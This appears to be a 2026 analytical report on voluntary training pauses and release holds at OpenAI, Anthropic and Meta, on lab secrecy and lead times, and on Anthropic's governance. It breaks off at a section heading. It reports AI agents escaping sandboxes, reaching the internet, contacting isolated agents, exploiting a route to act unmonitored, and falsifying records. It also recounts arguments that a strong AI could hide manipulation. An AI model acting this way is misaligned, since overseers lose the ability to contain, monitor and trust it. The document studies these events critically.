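In all nine cases below, the company itself decided to stop, and there is no public sign that a rival had agreed to stop with it.

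| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | The model's skill at finding software flaws | General release | February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI: Astra work | Signs that Astra might be "Critical" for cyberattacks | Internal work that did not meet stricter controls | Under four weeks | Delayed research |
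| OpenAI: training for release | The Hugging Face breach and the same signs about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Delayed research |
| OpenAI: largest run | The same | One planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Delayed research |
| Anthropic: tests and training | Followed its own models' breaches of outside organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear |
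| OpenAI: September | An agent reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A competitive cost, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its task | One release | Cancelled; successor seven weeks later | One product update |
| Meta: Muse | Safety and security concerns | One release | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: next model | No incident | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Disputed |

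Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks and gets higher scores for better results. A lab that stops one stage can still use its researchers and computers for the other.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code. On 7 August it paused any work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

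Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest planned runs were on hold. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is more accurate than saying it paused training.

The August stops are the clearest case of a written threshold having some effect. OpenAI acted partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" level, which requires safeguards even before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because the breach and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, outsiders can't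 tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough to cause the stops.

OpenAI wrote that its higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the delays were short. OpenAI started its largest run ten days after the announcement and began releasing Astra six days later.

### The September pause and how it ended

OpenAI's September pause covered more than its August stops. After an agent got onto the internet on 20 September, the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Because this condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, outsiders had no way to measure whether it had been met.

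The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training restarted.

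It also reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring but limited, because an agent might still find a route that takes more effort to exploit.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI's main change to how it trains these models was to bar them from the internet. In a trial review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Because the review took place earlier, their report doesn't show that training resumed with those flaws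 still open.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. During those weeks, a rival considering its own pause could not have known that OpenAI had resumed. OpenAI has since argued that a lab that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI could partly solve this problem by announcing the end of each of its own pauses on the day it happens.

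OpenAI paused while its main rival, Anthropic, carried on and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt it competitively. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI has not said how much.

### Models the companies held back

The longest case is Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release from February to June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 each. In October, Amodei wrote on X that withholding the model had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post.

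Anthropic held back the release of Mythos because of what the model could do, before criminals had a chance to use it, and accepted a delay of months. But it did not stop developing AI, and a model that a lab keeps to itself can still be stolen or escape. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar point in November, when it said that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

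OpenAI gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced the decision on 28 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited only seven weeks for the update. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra and began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November.

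Meta's case is the hardest to assess. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies also often postpone models because they aren't good enough to sell, and without a test result or an original launch date, nobody outside Meta can tell which reason explains this delay.

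### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

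Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also moved technical staff to safety work, began setting up computing systems that better protect weights, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is limited in scope. Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse, and points out that the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, on 9 November.

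Anthropic also began a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research.

Some people doubt that the delay was real. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin.

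The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, is evidence against this suspicion. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A company that lies in a prospectus risks serious legal trouble, so some work probably was delayed. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for Amodei's essay a month later.

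Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, given how close the leading companies are. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, based on a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic continued other research and development during the six weeks, so starting one stage later did not hold up all of its work.

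In the same model, the 14-day waiting period could matter more. If it applied throughout the coming acceleration of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts have very wide ranges and concern technology that doesn't exist yet, but the difference between the two measures makes sense because a waiting period applies to every new frontier model, while a late start happens only once.

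In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. METR made the estimate after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

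The delay is still the best example of restraint in training. Nothing had gone wrong beforehand, the delay affected the next generation of models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was in force. Anthropic stopped scaling because its security was not ready, which is roughly what its 2023 policy would have required, although it had withdrawn that promise nine months earlier.

### Suspensions the US government ordered

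Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's newest Sol model.

These orders show that the US government can stop a release very quickly. Neither company chose to stop, so the orders aren't evidence of whether either would pause willingly. A lab that expects an official order gives up less by delaying a release voluntarily, so these orders may partly explain later holds on cyber-capable models.

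### Before harm, for months, or alone

Most of the stops in training and testing followed an embarrassing incident and lasted between 11 days and several weeks. They covered only part of a company's work, and the company decided when it was safe to continue. The important exceptions were Anthropic, which held back Mythos and delayed its next model, and OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company waited for an attack or an escape by the model concerned.

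Only the hold on Mythos clearly lasted for months, and it applied to release, not training. No lab is publicly known to have stopped training its frontier models for that long. Google DeepMind, xAI and the main Chinese developers have not announced a comparable halt to training, so nearly everything known about such halts comes from two companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped while a rival continued. OpenAI paused for 11 days and Anthropic scheduled a six-week pause, and both were still at the front of the industry in December. This weakens the claim that a lab in a race cannot stop alone without falling behind. However, neither company had to decide what to do if the safety work took longer than its lead over rivals.

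Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need at least a year, and six weeks is less than an eighth of that. People who think alignment is easier will accept a shorter time, but even they would want to see a lab continue a pause after competitors began to overtake it.

Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic may be considering a stop of that kind. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at the two companies, and Exame relayed its findings on 24 November. Axios reported that unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. The options under debate included keeping future frontier models inside the labs and halting the training of even more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

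### Calls to slow down, and their conditions

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call was conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

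*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, shared its slogan with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

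Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. They can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is close to the lead Yudkowsky asked for, although Amodei hopes to gain it by coordinating with rivals, while Yudkowsky wanted one project to be well ahead of the others.

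Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult, so this needs government support.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

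Anthropic's unconditional commitment was therefore to let people watch. It made actual slowing depend on others.

Altman joined the call for a slowdown, warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable systems, and OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and offered Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company acting responsibly on its own. One advantage of his position over the others is that a company that believes it can act alone has no excuse to wait for its competitors. But he did not commit Meta to any future stop.

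Both leading companies went further on 30 November. Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would closely resemble the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and later withdrew, but it would bind every frontier lab. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's defence, because a law that covers its American rivals would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping. Amodei also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

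Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that labs agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. The two men wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

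OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI, the essay also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

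Lifland thinks both companies ask for too little. He argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so requires an international agreement. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks American labs should resume as slowly as they could without losing. He prefers limits on the computing power labs use for AI research to rules that depend on a model's measured danger, because nobody yet knows how to measure that danger well enough to settle disputes about it.

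Either approach requires someone inside the labs who can see whether they comply. Mowshowitz, who praised the promise to admit outside evaluators, writes that it has not fully held up in practice. The labs have let evaluators in, but with less access than employees have, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

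## Secrecy, lead time and alignment mindset: the criteria ratings leave out

Labs protect their trade secrets even from evaluators they have invited in. Companies lose marks in most ratings for disclosing little, whereas Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that AI researchers kept far too few secrets. His criteria also included a long lead, a commitment to the common good and an alignment mindset. The Future of Life Institute's Existential Safety domain comes closest to rating these, and no company got above a D+ in it in 2026.

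### What the labs keep to themselves

In 2021 Yudkowsky described five steps by which an AI discovery spreads. Researchers get a result inside the lab, the company announces it, a paper explains how to reproduce it, the code comes out, and finally the trained model does. Each step brings the researchers more prestige and, in his view, shortens the time left before somebody builds a system that kills everyone.

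The leading closed labs now mostly reveal little about their models beyond announcing them. In May, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) called frontier models "universally proprietary or closed". A small sign of this secrecy is that data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, include an estimate of the computing power used to train DeepSeek's V4 Pro but none for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8.

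DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download their main models. Other companies release some models openly and keep others closed. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only as a service, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026, although both have released other models openly. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model that scores more than nine points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

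Yudkowsky's idea of closure included both commercial secrecy and keeping information from colleagues who don't need it. If 150 employees know an idea, he said in 2021, some of them will eventually discuss it with outsiders over a beer. Ofer, a commenter on Yudkowsky's list, added that researchers can quit and use what they have learned at a rival. OpenAI has repeatedly lost senior people, including Anthropic's founders, to new rivals.

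### Outside evaluators, judged by both standards

The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for letting outsiders test a model before release. Under the 2017 standard, every outside tester is another person who could leak information, so an adequate project would screen them like employees and show them only what they need to see.

OpenAI ran into this conflict when it fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking secrets to one of the Hugging Face investigators, which the researchers deny. A lab could try to satisfy both standards by screening evaluators strictly and showing them test records but not its training methods. But evaluators may need to know how a model was trained before they can explain why it misbehaved. OpenAI removed some of this information from the investigators' public report.

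Secrecy can also make a project less safe. CronoDAS, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, objected that secrecy encourages groupthink, and that each additional person who understands a project might notice a stupid mistake before it happens. The Hugging Face breach supports this objection, since nobody at OpenAI connected the warnings that different people had seen. Strict need-to-know rules would make that failure more likely.

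### Leads of weeks and months

Yudkowsky wanted a lead of one to two years. The last model to come close was GPT-4, which topped Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Seventeen models held the top place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay ahead longer by releasing newer ones. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place for seven months in 2025, from the release of o3 in April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. But xAI's Grok 4 matched o3's score 84 days after o3 came out. If OpenAI had stopped at o3 to work on safety, it would have had less than three months before a rival caught up.

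The index is a limited measure of lead time because it counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and omits models that companies haven't released publicly. For example, Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for about four months, so it was further ahead than its public models showed. Even then, Amodei claimed a lead of only several months.

A lab's lead over open models is arguably more important, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI has published several estimates of this gap, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects:

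| Published | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two longer gaps are for particular skills, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown since May. If the gap is four months and a lab stopped for a year of safety work, an equally capable model would become free to download with eight months of the work left.

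Open models can already do some harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

In 2017, Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the best candidate for a long lead because it had "a great mass of superior people and unshared tools". He blamed Elon Musk for spoiling DeepMind's chances by starting an "openness fad" and an arms race. No company is an obvious candidate now.

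### Missions and conduct

Yudkowsky thought that the common good was one of the easier dimensions to satisfy, but that leaders couldn't satisfy it by publishing a mission statement or "vaguely nodding along". In 2017 he judged that OpenAI and DeepMind both had a long way to go.

The most useful evidence since then is what the companies did when following their stated missions meant giving something up. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns, above which all profit would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's 26% stake could still be worth an enormous amount, but if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders once imagined, investors and employees will get far more of the money than the founders planned.

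Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board it had promised DeepMind's founders, and it ended talks about giving the lab a separate legal structure. In the companies' favour, Anthropic gave up part of its lead by withholding Mythos, and OpenAI's safety committee has obtained at least two delays.

All of this concerns the short term, but the 2017 standard also covers what a company would do with a decisive advantage, which nobody can observe in advance. Yudkowsky expected the operators of the first AGI to hold a veto over everyone else's use of the technology, so he cared about their views on quite remote questions. If they decided that digital copies of human minds weren't people, he wrote, the result could be a universe where 99.9% of thinking beings had no rights, which he considered plausibly worse than extinction. OpenAI's mission doesn't specify who decides what benefits humanity,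 and Altman and Brockman's November 2026 promise to keep superintelligence under human control doesn't specify which humans.

### What MIRI researchers have said of the labs

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI was "out of the basement" on alignment mindset. He thought DeepMind might have some chance of saving the world if a closed group within it acquired strong security, trustworthy command and the right mindset. He considered OpenAI further behind on several dimensions, though its safety research was significantly better. As far as he knew, none of that research would apply to a serious AGI.

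Yudkowsky was also worried about Google's owners. He said Larry Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically and was liable to see attempts to align it as keeping it "chained up". Page and Sergey Brin still hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company.

By September 2021 Yudkowsky was gloomier. He thought the main obstacle was technical, and that even a few well-coordinated labs would fail to align a powerful system before somebody else built an unaligned one. He described most safety research as fake, pointless or predictable. He thought some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he doubted that Anthropic, then a new company, was interested in much besides making models bigger.

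Rob Bensinger gave a similar verdict in a comment under Yudkowsky's post when the list came out in 2022. He called the criteria "really basic stuff" and wrote that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all of them, and that he didn't think a secret one could plausibly exist.

They thought the labs mainly lacked a technical leader who could foresee new kinds of failure and invent deep solutions, and an understanding of what happens inside the models. MIRI wrote in its 2017 strategy, which Bensinger quoted in the same discussion, that developers should be able to account for how a system uses all of its AGI-level computation, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes. Yudkowsky expected researchers to end up with interesting pictures of a model's inner workings but no idea whether it was plotting against them.

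Later criticism drew on established engineering. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer from the refining and chemicals industry examines AI using methods such as probabilistic risk assessment, a standard way of managing the danger of equipment failure. Readers can judge such criticism without first accepting MIRI's theory of how AGI will behave.

### Are these the right criteria?

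A regulator could not use the alignment-mindset criterion as Yudkowsky wrote it, because it required trusting him or Nate Soares. He made one partial exception, for Paul Christiano, the only other person he had seen attempt "deep macro alignment work". Yudkowsky thought Christiano's plan was far too expensive, but wouldn't rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026, but that is an oversight role, a much weaker position than running the technical work.

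The criterion looked even less practical by 2022. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. This admission was honest, and perhaps what one would hope for from someone with the right mindset, but it left a lab that wanted to follow their advice with very little to act on.

People who share some of Yudkowsky's concerns also dispute his technical advice. He says an adequate project should build a minimal AGI for one limited task. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Bensinger, argued that this might be harder than giving an AI humanity's considered wishes. She wrote that an agent's goals may have a fairly short mathematical description, while an instruction to do a task without "undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. Yudkowsky answered that learning what people want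 would be much harder, because human judges can be fooled and a very intelligent system would face choices unlike any in its training.

The larger dispute is about whether developers can learn by trial and error. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields would "get there", and that rejecting them wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. On this view, a lab can write down how its system should behave, test it, fix the faults and repeat, so it doesn't need a two-year lead or a genius who can foresee everything. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay from February 2026, quotes him at length in order to disagree.

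Several people made a version of this argument to Yudkowsky in 2021. They expected an AI inclined to manipulate its makers to show signs of it while it was still weak enough to catch. He replied that training could suppress manipulation in a weak system, but that a stronger one could rediscover the strategy and hide it. If the first serious failure is fatal, nobody can retrain the system afterwards.

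But he also conceded that it had become more plausible that AI would spend a while at roughly human levels before becoming superintelligent, because modern systems had improved with surprisingly little new design. He wasn't sure this would help, but it supports people who favour trial and error, because testing would teach them the most during that period.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in ways people could eventually see, the damage was recoverable, and the company tightened its controls, which is roughly how trial and error should work. However, a developer can't correct a fault it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what its agents were doing. Some of the agents had also falsified records.

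### The answer from high-reliability engineering

The February 2026 essay is by an AI safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers building missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe to the sun's corona. These engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and under what conditions. They understood the parts well enough to predict test results, and they checked their predictions against the results.

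*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* accepts that AI needs this kind of rigour but denies that a long specification would supply it. Suppose a company wants an AI that can found and run a business as well as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for Amazon's later cloud-computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things its makers hadn't thought of.

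Replying to a reader, the essay's author also distinguished reliability from robustness. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail almost every time in cold rain. Developers can test an AI only where its mistakes are survivable, but must then trust it in very different conditions. The essay itself argues that releasing slightly stronger models one after another doesn't remove the problem. If engineers feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they couldn't establish that it was safe by setting off one a tenth as powerful.

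This is a strong argument that a longer rulebook isn't enough, but it doesn't show that gradual testing is useless. The bomb comparison assumes a sudden threshold that small tests can't reveal, and the two sides disagree about whether AI has one. Readers of the essay suggested more modest uses of engineering, such as making narrow tasks very reliable or limiting how much computing power and electricity an AI can use. A lab could do both without settling how hard alignment is.

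Time is a problem for both sides. An earlier discussion of what AI companies could learn from high-reliability organisations included the example of a health system with five hospitals that apparently needed eight years of management reform to reduce serious safety failures. The source was vague about its measurements, and a software company may change faster than a hospital. But even if reform were much quicker, a lab whose rivals are months behind couldn't wait for it unless the rivals waited too.

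An outside rater could assess one part of the alignment-mindset standard without trusting anyone's genius. Yudkowsky asked projects to write down the assumptions their safety depends on and to monitor whether each remains true. Google DeepMind's safety cases are a step in this direction, and a rater could ask every lab for such a list. OpenAI's list would have included the assumption that agents in its hacking tests could not reach one another or the internet, which was false for weeks before the company acted.

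## Why the best-rated lab is still criticised: Anthropic

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, partly because it writes down more of its safety plans than its rivals. In Summer 2026 it led five of the six domains. The Future of Life Institute credited it with a comparatively detailed safety framework that includes a commitment to outside audits, and with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Anthropic also publishes the standing instructions it gives Claude and a description of how Claude should behave. Unlike most labs, it has a named risk officer.

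Anthropic's critics tend to merge the charges that its grades mostly reward disclosure, that it is less safe than it looks, and that it speeds up the AI race it warns about. Each charge needs separate evidence, because a company could be very careful and still speed up the race, or be secretive and still be safe.

### How much of the lead is disclosure

Anthropic's best grade is for Information Sharing, but that domain adds little to its lead over its closest rivals. The average of the letter grades in the other five domains is 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI and 1.80 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.42 points on this measure, compared with 0.45 when Information Sharing is included.

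Recalculating the scores cannot remove the effect of disclosure on the other domains. That effect probably explains a good part of Anthropic's lead over companies that publish little, such as DeepSeek. It explains much less of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which publish nearly as much as it does.

Anthropic's B in Governance and Accountability was the highest grade in that domain, but it warrants more caution. One of the domain's indicators is company structure, and some of the documents that determined who controlled Anthropic were not public when the panel graded the company.

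### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added an unusual check on its board. It gave a special class of stock, Class T, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. According to a later Anthropic announcement, they do this "in consultation with Anthropic". The trustees advise the company but can't dismiss its chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

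*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs. None of them is an AI safety researcher, though Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that he acted improperly, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its management.

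The Trust's share of the board grew in stages, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The majority lapsed soon afterwards, when one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026. That left three Trust directors and three others, with Amodei, as chief executive, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October. The Trust, which was responsible for filling the seat, therefore went more than four months without the majority it was entitled to appoint.

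Stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a failsafe that protects stockholders and says the required supermajority grows over time. Anthropic's account of the Trust gives no percentage. An early post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that anyone who read the full agreement would immediately see that the Trust had no real power.

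loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that lets stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished at the time. A separate voting agreement, which might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways, was also unpublished. Anthropic has described the Trust as an experiment and said it needed a way to fix mistakes. That is a fair reason for an override, but it doesn't explain why outsiders couldn't read the terms.

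### What Amazon and Google hold

Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction by the investor site Augment that predates the public filing. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents that the New York Times obtained in 2025. Neither company has much formal power over Anthropic, because its strategic partners mostly hold shares that normally carry no votes.

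They have more practical power, since Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023, but it still helped defeat the board.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main filing for the listing, created a single Class F share for the seven co-founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, describes how this arrangement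 divides the board.

| | Before the listing | Under the listing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the Trust chooses alone | Four | Three |
| Directors other stockholders choose | Three | Three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Directors who need both sides' agreement | None | One, nominated by the Trust but subject to a board committee's consent |
| Who can overrule the Trust | A large supermajority of stockholders | The founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |

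The founders are expected to control the board committee that handles nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make nomination decisions, but that Anthropic qualifies for an exemption and has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is Dario Amodei's sister. To dismiss him against the founders' wishes, the Trust would therefore probably need the vote of a director whose appointment the founders had approved.

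Anthropic answers in its filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A majority of the seven decides how to cast the Class F vote, so Amodei can't decide alone. The structure also protects the company from the kind of investor pressure that broke OpenAI's board. But the Trust was supposed to be independent of the founders as well as of investors, and it is now a weaker check on the founders. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

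Anthropic got the better grade for governance, but OpenAI's arrangements are stricter in two respects. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, whereas Anthropic's must balance its mission against stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. Two attorneys general also hold OpenAI to written terms. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance mission, returns and other interests, so the public, which Anthropic is supposed to benefit, cannot sue.

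Academics quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

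There seems to be no public case of the Trust opposing Anthropic's management. Anthropic's earlier scaling policy required the company to consult the Trust before changing it, so the trustees presumably knew about the weaker pause commitment before it took effect in February 2026, but nobody has reported that they objected. They may have settled disagreements privately. At OpenAI, by contrast, at least one member of the safety committee has testified under oath that the committee asked for delays and got them.

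### Departing employees

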